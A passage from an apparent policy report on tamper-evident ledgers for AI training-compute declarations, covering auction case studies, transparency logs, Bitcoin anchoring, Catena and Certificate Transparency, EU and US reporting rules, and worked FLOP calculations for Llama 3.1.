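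The reform changed the organiser and the auction system together, so the 175% increase that Deininger and colleagues found can't be attributed to open data alone. *Effects of the 2014 Ukrainian land decentralization reform*, a study from Wageningen University, compared farmland auctions run by local councils with those run by the central agency. The councils' auctions were 28 percentage points more likely to succeed, and their winning bids were 25% higher. Some of the 175% may therefore come from putting councils in charge. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, even with the higher success rate added, because a 25% difference in bids is much smaller.

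The land-lease research also does not test what a blockchain adds, because nobody ran the same auctions with and without one. It does show that a system with a central database could raise far more money than the arrangements it replaced. Deininger and colleagues say those arrangements had included unsuccessful attempts at digitisation. SETAM's pilot, with its 34.3% rise on nine plots, was apparently one of these attempts.

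ARMA eventually changed systems too. According to Transparency International Ukraine, the 2019 sales helped prompt new rules for selling seized assets at the end of 2022. Further amendments followed in November 2023, and ARMA now sells such property only through Prozorro.Sale. ARMA (2025) reports that the first lot, 1,201 tonnes of wheat, sold on 7 March 2024 for 4.9 million hryvnias, and that almost 180 successful auctions in the first year brought in about 381 million hryvnias. An independent company, chosen competitively, now organises each sale, which removes one of the conflicts that critics had found at SETAM. But someone still has to value the property, and bidders can still make private agreements.

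### The Borzhava sale

On 8 January 2026, ARMA auctioned 460 hectares of land and several ski-lift stations on Borzhava, a mountain meadow in western Ukraine. The winning bids totalled 89.5 million hryvnias, although the initial valuation had been above 1 billion. Transparency International Ukraine reports that ARMA refused to sign the auction records after receiving information from NABU and another investigative agency. It concluded that people whose assets were under arrest had taken part, and that the participants had probably colluded.

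Deininger and colleagues had called the online land-lease system "collusion-proof". If ARMA is right about Borzhava, that description is too strong for the state's online auctions in general. Open data let journalists and officials see the low price and look into the buyers, but the data could not make the bidders compete. The price alone does not prove collusion, since the original valuation may have been much too high. The auction data do not include a second valuation or evidence of contact between the bidders, one of which would be needed to settle the question.

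One of the buyers has sued ARMA. He wants the court to declare ARMA's refusal to sign unlawful, and says the agency is blocking deposits of more than 34 million hryvnias. ARMA has told the auction organiser to hold a new sale and has asked law enforcement to investigate possible manipulation. It has won a similar dispute before. A company called Goldenflora made the highest bid at an ARMA auction, signed the record and paid, but ARMA cancelled the sale because of a poor valuation. According to Transparency International Ukraine, the court decided that ARMA may cancel an auction if the property was undervalued, even when the buyer has met all the auction's requirements.

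## What an append-only public record can prove

An append-only public ledger of compute declarations can offer five guarantees: that a declaration is in the ledger, that the ledger has only grown since an earlier date, that the declaration existed by a certain time, that a particular developer signed it, and that every reader sees the same ledger. Each guarantee depends on its own assumptions about the cryptography and about who keeps and compares copies. A system can offer some of these guarantees without the others.

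### Inclusion and consistency

Inclusion means that a given entry is in the record. A developer can test this with a Merkle proof, as the third bidder did in the eight-bid auction. The test assumes that nobody can find two files with the same hash, and that the developer has the same top hash as everyone else. It covers only one version of the record, so the operator could later drop the entry and publish a new top hash.

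Consistency means that each new version contains all of the old one, in the same order. Suppose the register holds four declarations in March, with the top hash h1234, and eight in June. An auditor who saved the March hash asks the operator for h5678, combines the two, and compares the result with the June top hash. If the operator has changed any of the first four declarations, the hashes will not match. The auditor doesn't need copies of the declarations, and the proof stays short even for a very large register.

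But someone independent of the operator must have kept the March hash. If the auditor gets it from the operator in June, the operator can rewrite the four declarations, compute a new "March" hash from them, and pass the test.

### Dates

Log operators usually date the entries themselves. In SCITT, for example, an internet standard that Birkholz and colleagues published in June 2026, a developer sends a signed statement about a product to a transparency service, which adds it to a log, records the time and returns a receipt. The receipt proves that the statement is in the log, and the developer can pass it on to customers or regulators. SCITT works with any kind of ledger. But as Fassbender points out, it leaves the operator in control of both the evidence and the timeline, so a cooperative operator could backdate a safety evaluation.

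One remedy is a timestamping authority, a company that signs a hash together with the time on its own clock. EU law presumes that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate. The weakness of this remedy is that the authority's old timestamps become invalid if somebody steals its key and its certificate is revoked for that reason. They remain valid if the authority closes down in an orderly way.

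Anchoring in Bitcoin avoids the dependence on one company, and Fassbender's proposal would add it to SCITT. The service would anchor each statement or, at intervals, the top hash of the whole log. An anchor shows that the data existed before a particular Bitcoin block, but the block's timestamp is only approximate. The record-keepers who produce blocks set the timestamps, within limits, and a timestamp can be about two hours ahead of the real time. Block 156114 has a timestamp about two hours earlier than that of the block before it. Anchors therefore can't settle which of two files came first on a given afternoon, but they are precise enough for a declaration about a training run that lasted three months.

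An anchor also shows only that a file is at least as old as the block, and the file may be much older. It does not show that the file was the only one. A developer could anchor ten declarations with ten different totals, each with a valid proof, and reveal whichever suits it when a regulator asks. Fassbender describes a related problem with logs. A bare top hash does not identify the log it came from or the number of entries, so an auditor who finds two anchored hashes cannot tell whether they are successive versions of one log or rival versions. The draft recommends anchoring a fuller record that names the service, gives the size of the log and refers to the previous anchor.

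The draft requires anyone verifying an anchor to wait for six blocks, or about an hour, and to confirm independently that the block belongs to the main Bitcoin chain. Fassbender acknowledges that his verification software does not yet confirm this independently, because it takes the block data from a single website.

### Authorship

To attribute a signed declaration to a developer, a regulator needs a reliable register of keys and must assume that the key was not stolen and that nobody can forge signatures. A developer that regrets a declaration may later claim that its key was stolen. An anchor weakens that claim if it shows that the signed declaration existed long before the developer reported any theft.

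A signature on a file does not show who produced the file. One company can copy another's model weights, hash them and sign the hash, and the signature will be valid.

### How Catena prevents equivocation

Suppose a log operator wants to help a developer deceive its investors and the European regulator. The operator shows the regulator a log whose twelfth entry gives 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the threshold for extra duties, and shows the investors a log whose twelfth entry gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Each log grows consistently, and each inclusion proof passes. The regulator and the investors will discover the equivocation only if they compare top hashes, and Tomescu and Devadas warn in *Catena* that such comparisons may come late or never happen.

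Catena, a system built at MIT, stops the operator from creating two versions of the record. Like SETAM's anchors, it relies on Bitcoin's rule against double spending. The operator makes a first Bitcoin transaction and tells everybody which one it is. Each later transaction spends the money left over from the one before and has two parts. One contains the hash of a new entry and can never be spent, and the other returns the remaining money to the operator.

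To produce two versions of the twelfth entry, the operator would have to spend the money from the eleventh transaction twice. Anyone who sees a confirmed twelfth transaction that correctly spends the eleventh can therefore rule out a second version without searching the rest of Bitcoin.

With Catena, Tomescu and Devadas made the check light enough to run on a phone. In November 2016 the whole Bitcoin blockchain took up almost 90 gigabytes, but a Catena user needed only the block headers, about 35 megabytes, and roughly 600 bytes for each entry. The user's software must follow the chain of payments back to the first transaction. If it only looks for transactions that the operator signed, the operator can put two conflicting versions in unrelated transactions and show each reader only one.

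Publishing an entry cost about 12 cents in 2016, when a bitcoin was worth $707. At $44,000, close to the price in early December 2026, the same bitcoin fee would be about $7. The operator can publish one entry per block, or about one every ten minutes, and readers should wait an hour before relying on it. These limits don't matter much for a compute register, because one entry can be the top hash of a log with thousands of declarations.

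Catena's guarantee holds only if everybody starts from the same first transaction and Bitcoin does not split. An operator who gives the regulator and the investors different first transactions has created two logs. A government could address this by printing the transaction's number in its official gazette. Bitcoin did split temporarily in March 2013, when a software fault divided the network into two competing chains and a user spent the same money twice at an exchange. Even if both conditions hold, the operator can hide the newest entries from a reader, who would then see an old version of the log but not a contradictory one.

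Someone who steals the operator's key can add false entries or end the log, but cannot show different entries to different people. Catena makes sure that all readers see the same statements, so anyone who knows that one is wrong can object. Tomescu and Devadas stress that it does not prevent incorrect statements.

### Accurate entries that mislead

An entry can pass all these tests and still be false. It can also be true but misleading, as the bids in the allegedly undervalued sales at SETAM would have been. In a 2017 paper on blockchain and auditing, the accounting bodies CPA Canada and the AICPA warned that a transaction on a blockchain may still be fraudulent, between related parties, or linked to an off-chain side agreement.

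Suppose a cloud company records that it has rented 5,000 chips to a developer for three months, and both companies sign the entry. A separate contract that neither records gives the developer another 15,000 for the same period. The entry is genuine, but anyone who estimates the developer's computing from it will underestimate it by a factor of four.

A ledger cannot by itself reveal an omission such as the side agreement. Assurance that the record is complete has to come from the way the surrounding system works. Two existing systems provide it. One makes unrecorded items useless, and the other has each interested person look for their own entry.

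### Certificates that browsers refuse

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity. A certification authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site. Browsers trust many such authorities, and any of them can technically issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

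The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that many modern browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed confirmations from at least two logs. An attacker with a false certificate for the bank must either log it, where the bank may see it, or have these browsers reject it. Because unlogged certificates are of little use in these browsers, the logs contain nearly all the certificates they accept.

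The system proved its value in September 2015, when Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. A certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec had issued it. Symantec said this happened during internal testing. Google then announced that its Chrome browser would require Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. Google could insist on this because a certificate that Chrome rejects is of little use to a website.

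A later case shows how much detection depends on somebody checking the logs. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that somebody had entered the wrong address. All twelve appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice for more than 18 months.

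Cloudflare was better placed than most companies to notice the certificates, because it operates some of the logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. But its monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, it had too many certificates to review by hand, and it had not switched on alerts for all its domains because they produced so much noise. Outsiders spotted the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports before acting on a third message, sent to a public mailing list. The company found no evidence that anybody had misused the certificates.

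Cloudflare says the discovery was also lucky because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 to look up domain names, unlike browsers, don't require certificates to be logged. These programs would have treated Fina's certificates the same way if Fina had left them out of the logs.

A regulator could apply the browsers' rule to AI by forbidding cloud companies to host a model unless its developer has logged a declaration. This would put pressure on developers who want to sell access to their models. It would not affect a model used only internally, since the developer never has to present it to anyone who could refuse it. The rule would also only catch missing declarations, not declarations with wrong totals.

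### Customers who check their own balances

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold coins for their customers, and some have lost or misused them. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customer money missing, several competitors began publishing evidence that they could repay all their customers. An exchange can show what it holds by signing a message with the keys to its coins. Showing what it owes is harder, because it benefits from leaving debts out.

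One method uses a Merkle tree that adds up balances as well as combining hashes. Suppose an exchange owes 10 coins to Ada, 20 to Ben, 5 to Carla and 15 to David. It owes 50 in total but has only 35. To hide the gap, it leaves David out of the tree and publishes a total of 35:

```
                 total: 35
                /         \
             30            Carla: 5
            /  \
      Ada: 10   Ben: 20
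```

Ada asks for her proof. She adds her 10 coins to the 20 beside them and then adds 5, and the result matches the published total and top hash. Ben's and Carla's checks succeed too. Only David can discover the fraud, because the exchange cannot give him a proof that includes his 15 coins. If he never asks, the exchange appears to be solvent. (The customers' software must also reject negative balances, or the exchange could include David and cancel him out with an invented customer who has −15 coins.)

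The chance of detection depends on how many customers check and how many the exchange leaves out. If each customer has a 5% chance of checking, an exchange that omits one customer has a 95% chance of escaping notice. If it omits 100, the chance that none of them checks is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. But the exchange knows who logs in regularly, so it can lower its risk by omitting large accounts whose owners have been inactive for years. David also needs evidence that he is a customer, such as a signed statement of his balance. Otherwise the exchange can deny that it owes him anything.

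A secret training run has no equivalent of David, because nobody outside the developer expects to find it on the list. The closest equivalents are the companies that supply the chips, the electricity or the building. They could report their side of each deal, and a verifier could compare those reports with the developer's declarations, which is the idea behind compute accounting.

### A database, a log or a blockchain

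A regulator that collects compute declarations could store them in an ordinary database, publish them in a transparency log like those for certificates, or share a blockchain with other organisations. They differ mainly in who has to trust whom:

| | Regulator's database | Transparency log | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could rewrite old entries | The regulator | The operator, but anyone who kept an earlier top hash could detect it | On a permissioned chain, enough of the record-keepers acting together; on Bitcoin, only somebody with enormous computing power |
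| Cost | One system to run | One system, plus outsiders who monitor it; anchoring costs a few dollars each time | Several organisations run servers and agree on software, or users pay a fee per entry |
| Confidentiality | The regulator decides who sees what | The operator can publish only hashes, but then outsiders cannot read the entries | Record-keepers normally hold copies, unless the software restricts them |
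| What outsiders rely on | The regulator's honesty and competence | Somebody comparing versions and reading entries | Enough record-keepers being independent of one another |

If the main worry is that developers will mislead the regulator, a database is enough, because an append-only log or a blockchain would store the same false declarations. A log becomes useful when people also have reason to doubt the regulator. It would stop officials from quietly changing an entry to protect a favoured company, and let a developer prove what it had filed and when.

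Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check in a compute log. Certificate Transparency works because certificates are public and anyone can search for those issued for their own domain. Developers treat the details of their training runs as trade secrets, so a compute log would probably contain hashes of those details, perhaps with a few public facts such as the developer's name and the date. Outsiders could then check that a developer had filed something and had not changed it since, but only the regulator could check the contents.

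A blockchain has an advantage when several parties need to write to the same record, none of them will let another keep it, and their entries can conflict. For example, two rival states might agree to track advanced chips sold across their border. If each state keeps its own register, the same chip may appear in both or in neither. On a shared blockchain, the servers that maintain the register can reject a sale by anyone who is not the registered owner. If each state ran two servers and every change needed approval from three of the four, neither state could change the register alone, but either could block all changes.

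Compute declarations don't conflict in this way. Each has one author, and one developer's total doesn't rule out another's, so the record-keepers would only have to agree on the order in which entries arrived. SCITT suits this simpler case because it deals with statements that each have a single issuer. Two states that distrust each other could each run a log and exchange top hashes every week. They could also ask a group of outside witnesses to sign each new top hash. Either arrangement would give them most of the benefit of a shared blockchain without having to run one together. Tomescu and Devadas note that reputable witnesses may be hard to find, and Catena avoids the need for them by relying on Bitcoin.

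### SLAFKA and nuclear material

The closest precedent for a ledger of compute declarations comes from nuclear regulation. Facilities that hold uranium or plutonium must account for it, and inspectors check their records. In 2019 Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, partnered with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, to build a blockchain for these records. They demonstrated the prototype, SLAFKA, in Helsinki on 10 March 2020, according to the Stimson Center's *Blockchain Prototype for Safeguarding Nuclear Material Unveiled & Demonstrated* (2020).

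SLAFKA is a permissioned blockchain modelled on the central database that STUK already used. The Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* describes three kinds of entry. One facility records shipping a batch of material, another records receiving it, and the regulator records verifying the material. Because the sender and the receiver each make an entry, a batch that leaves one facility and never arrives should stand out.

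The designers also had to protect sensitive information, as a compute register would. The Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA* explains that a facility can see only the material it holds or is about to receive, while the regulator sees everything. SLAFKA therefore demonstrated that a shared ledger can keep competitors' records separate. But facilities can do little to check the regulator, since none of them can read the whole record. This makes SLAFKA closer to a well-protected database than to the public logs for certificates.

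In SLAFKA, only the regulator can mark a batch as verified, and it does so when inspectors examine the material's location and composition. The ledger then preserves their finding. If two facilities agreed to record a shipment that never took place, their entries would match, and the false shipment could go unnoticed until an inspector checked. Material that no facility had declared would not appear in the ledger.

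A demonstration can show that such software works, but not that it finds more errors than the database it would replace. STUK told NEI Magazine that the pilot would investigate whether a blockchain could solve problems with keeping and processing nuclear records over the long term. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so people may need these records long after today's computer systems have disappeared.

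### What happens when signatures weaken

A record kept for decades also depends on its cryptography for that long, and some of the cryptography now in use has turned out to be weaker than experts believed. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told the operators of sensitive government systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. According to the notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. A day later the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

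Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The statement names no algorithms. It says the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

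Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve mathematics, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement does not specify whether such mathematics is affected. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the warning covers anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, another common method. His advice is about what to replace and does not establish that either method is broken.

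Suppose a developer signs a compute declaration in 2026, and by 2035 people can work out its private key from its public key. A forger could then write a different declaration, date it 2026 and give it a valid signature. The developer could also disown the real declaration by claiming that somebody had forged it. An anchor, in this case a hash of the real signed declaration recorded in Bitcoin in 2026, would settle the matter by showing that the declaration existed before forgery was possible. The forger could not produce a 2026 anchor for the false one.

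This protection works as long as the hashes remain secure. The joint statement gives some indirect reassurance. The companies say the US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards builds its signatures from hash functions, including SHA-256. The reassurance is incomplete because a ledger also depends on nobody finding two files with the same hash, and those signatures rely much less on that property.

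The damage from a break in signatures would depend on the ledger. Bitcoin nodes choose between rival histories by the work behind them, which depends on hashes, so forged signatures would not by themselves rewrite old blocks. They would let thieves spend other people's bitcoins, including those used to continue a Catena log. If the price of bitcoin then collapsed, fewer people would find it worthwhile to produce blocks, and rewriting recent ones would cost less. A permissioned blockchain is more exposed because its servers approve blocks by signing them. Anyone who could forge three of SETAM's four signatures could write a complete false history, and only anchors or outside copies would expose it.

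Operators can prepare by adding post-quantum signatures now and by periodically hashing the whole record with a newer function and anchoring the result. They have to do this before the old methods fail, because an anchor made afterwards could cover a forged record. The replacements may not last either. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers using one of its Claude models found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that no production system yet used. A ledger meant to last for decades therefore needs people who can keep replacing its cryptography.

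## What AI developers report about training compute and how it is calculated

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI developers must follow their safety rules, but only the EU requires developers to report how much they used, and they report it to the European Commission in confidence. A public ledger of compute declarations would therefore have little to record today, unless developers volunteered their totals or the law changed.

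### Who has to report a figure

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. This includes foreign companies that offer a model in the EU. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the rule. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It expects companies to estimate the total before a large run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must track the compute they actually use during training and after release.

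In the notification, the developer gives the total to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and describes how it estimated that figure. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If a developer fails to notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, it can classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer.

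Smaller models come under a weaker rule. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer must keep technical documentation, including the amount of computing used for training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are largely exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

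California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, developers must publish how they manage serious risks and report certain safety incidents. They don't have to publish or file the compute total that brought them under the law.

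New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Jones Walker, an earlier version also set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, requires the same risk frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also file a statement with the state's financial regulator, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists only identity, contact details and ownership among its contents. The regulator's new AI office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it might later ask developers to report compute.

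The US federal government briefly had a broader scheme. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the Commerce Department on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total capacity. Officials could have compared the two sets of reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

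### Whether anybody checks the figures

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over model developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the size of the evaluation unit just before the powers took effect.

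The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers and covered safety, copyright and transparency. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the subjects as security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models (quoted from Euronews in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The requested documentation may have covered compute, but neither Virkkunen nor the press reports mention officials comparing a declared total with a developer's machines.

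It's also doubtful that the office could make such a comparison on site. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 allow it to carry out on-site inspections, with a court's permission where national law requires it. But according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these powers apply to certain AI systems, meaning the products built on models. The Commission's list of its powers over model developers does not include inspections. An employee is more likely than an inspection to reveal a false total. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a whistleblower channel, and a developer that gives a misleading answer to a formal request risks a fine.

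The amendments mostly delayed rules for high-risk uses of AI and rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so they left the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold unchanged. The Commission can raise it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. By April 2026, tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would mean fewer declarations to check. It would also remove some developers' reason to understate their compute, since a model at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would no longer be near the threshold.

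### Two calculations for Llama 3.1

The Commission accepts any reasonable method of estimating compute and describes two, one based on the model and its data and the other on the chips. Meta published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to use both.

The first method uses the number of parameters, or weights, and the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. For most large language models, the total is roughly

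C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

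6 × 405 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well below the American ones.

The second method multiplies the number of chips (N), the length of the run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Utilisation here is the share of peak speed that the run achieved. It is far below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, all 16,384 chips together perform about 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> a day, and reach 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> in about 68 days.

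Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to know, and the result moves in proportion to it:

| Utilisation | Days needed for 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Total after 68 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 40% | 68 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 30% | 90 | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The two methods agree in this example because the 68 days were calculated from the total, so their agreement isn't evidence that the total is right. A developer that supplies every number can always choose a utilisation that makes the two methods agree. The hardware method is a check only if the verifier learns the number of chips and the dates from someone other than the developer, such as the data centre's owner.

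Both formulas are easy to misapply. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and P should count only those. For a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. In the hardware formula, the peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both kinds of operation equally.

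### The 30% margin

The Commission asks that the actual total be, in the developer's best judgement, within 30% of the reported figure. Developers also have to document their assumptions. The margin is sensible for an estimate made before training begins, but it matters near the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. The same could happen with any estimate above about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

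The margin is also slightly stricter on underestimates, which a regulator has more reason to worry about, because the Commission measures the error against the reported figure and not the true one. A developer that assumes 40% utilisation when the true rate is 30% overstates its compute by a third, but the error is 25% of the reported figure and so acceptable. A developer that assumes 30% when the true rate is 40% understates its compute by 33% of the reported figure, which exceeds the margin.

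A ledger entry can therefore be wrong by a quarter without being dishonest. If a developer declares 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a run and a verifier later measures 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the difference does not show that the developer lied. To show that, the verifier needs either a difference larger than the margin or the developer's working notes.

### What counts towards the total

Even with perfect measurements, two honest developers could report different totals for the same work, because somebody has to decide which computing belongs to the model. The Commission's general rule is to include everything that contributed to the model's abilities. Its guidelines then draw some finer lines:

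| Computing | Included in the EU total? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's own later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate | No |
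| Training a separate model to grade answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote, can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, the best tenth of 10 trillion written by a model with 400 billion parameters. Writing text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so generating the 10 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The total is 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the developer has to notify the Commission. If the synthetic data are publicly accessible, the total for the same model is only 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

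The Commission made the exception because public synthetic text may look just like other public text, so developers may not be able to tell what to count. But the exception means a verifier would have to know which data were public and when, as well as what the chips did.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. In this stage, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. If the model makes 16 attempts of equal length at each task and learns from four, generating the attempts takes 16 × 2 = 32 operations per parameter for each token of an attempt's length, and learning from the four takes 4 × 6 = 24. A developer that applies the usual formula only to the text used for learning would miss more than half of the computation. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data presumably covers the discarded attempts,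 though the Commission doesn't mention them specifically in its guidelines.

Distillation can make the total much smaller than the compute that contributed to a model's abilities. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, often with a fraction of the compute, and the small model inherits some of the larger one's abilities. The compute used to generate the larger model's answers would normally count toward the total as synthetic data, but the compute used to train the larger model does not. A small model declared at 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could have been trained to imitate one that took a hundred times as much, and the declaration would not show this.

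The guidelines are less clear about failed runs. They exclude research that helped only by teaching people something, which presumably covers a run that the developer abandoned. But many runs fail partway and restart from a saved copy of the weights, so the chips repeat several hours of work. A log of chip use includes this repeated work, while the formula based on parameters and tokens leaves it out. The gap is larger when developers repeat calculations to save memory. Redoing the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, and Llama 3.1 would have needed 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a declared total of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

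Fine-tuning by the original developer after release also adds to the total. If another company fine-tunes the model, it becomes responsible for the modified model only if its own training used more than a third of the original compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A third of Llama 3.1's total is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so another company could use 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to modify it, enough to put a new model on the threshold, without becoming responsible for the result.

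California's total for training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That list doesn't mention synthetic data. If California's officials read it narrowly and leave synthetic data out, the model with 70 billion parameters would have a total of 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP there and 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU.

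A useful compute declaration would therefore have to state the counting rule and give separate figures for the main run, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and later changes. A total alone is hard to compare with another developer's total or with physical evidence. Measurements from chips and electricity meters include all the work, even the kinds that the EU leaves out, so a verifier should expect an honest declaration to be lower than the measured total.

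### What developers publish

Meta's openness about Llama 3.1 was unusual. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, nine of them about compute and its environmental effects. Training compute, training data and how people use the models were among the topics the companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of that drop may reflect stricter scoring, since the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several.

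However, some individual companies have also disclosed less. In 2024, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that its model took 6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and it also disclosed the model's energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although it still had one of the three highest scores. Meta did not publish a technical report for its next flagship model, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

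Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, a score of zero for basic information about their models, which covers size and design. Outsiders who don't know a model's size can't use the formula based on parameters and tokens.

For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and several voluntarily disclosed their FLOP totals and hardware for the first time. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Wan and colleagues don't expect market pressure alone to improve disclosure on several of the topics companies are most secretive about. The EU's notification duty does not fill this gap for the public, because the Commission has promised to protect developers' trade secrets.

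### How outsiders estimate the rest

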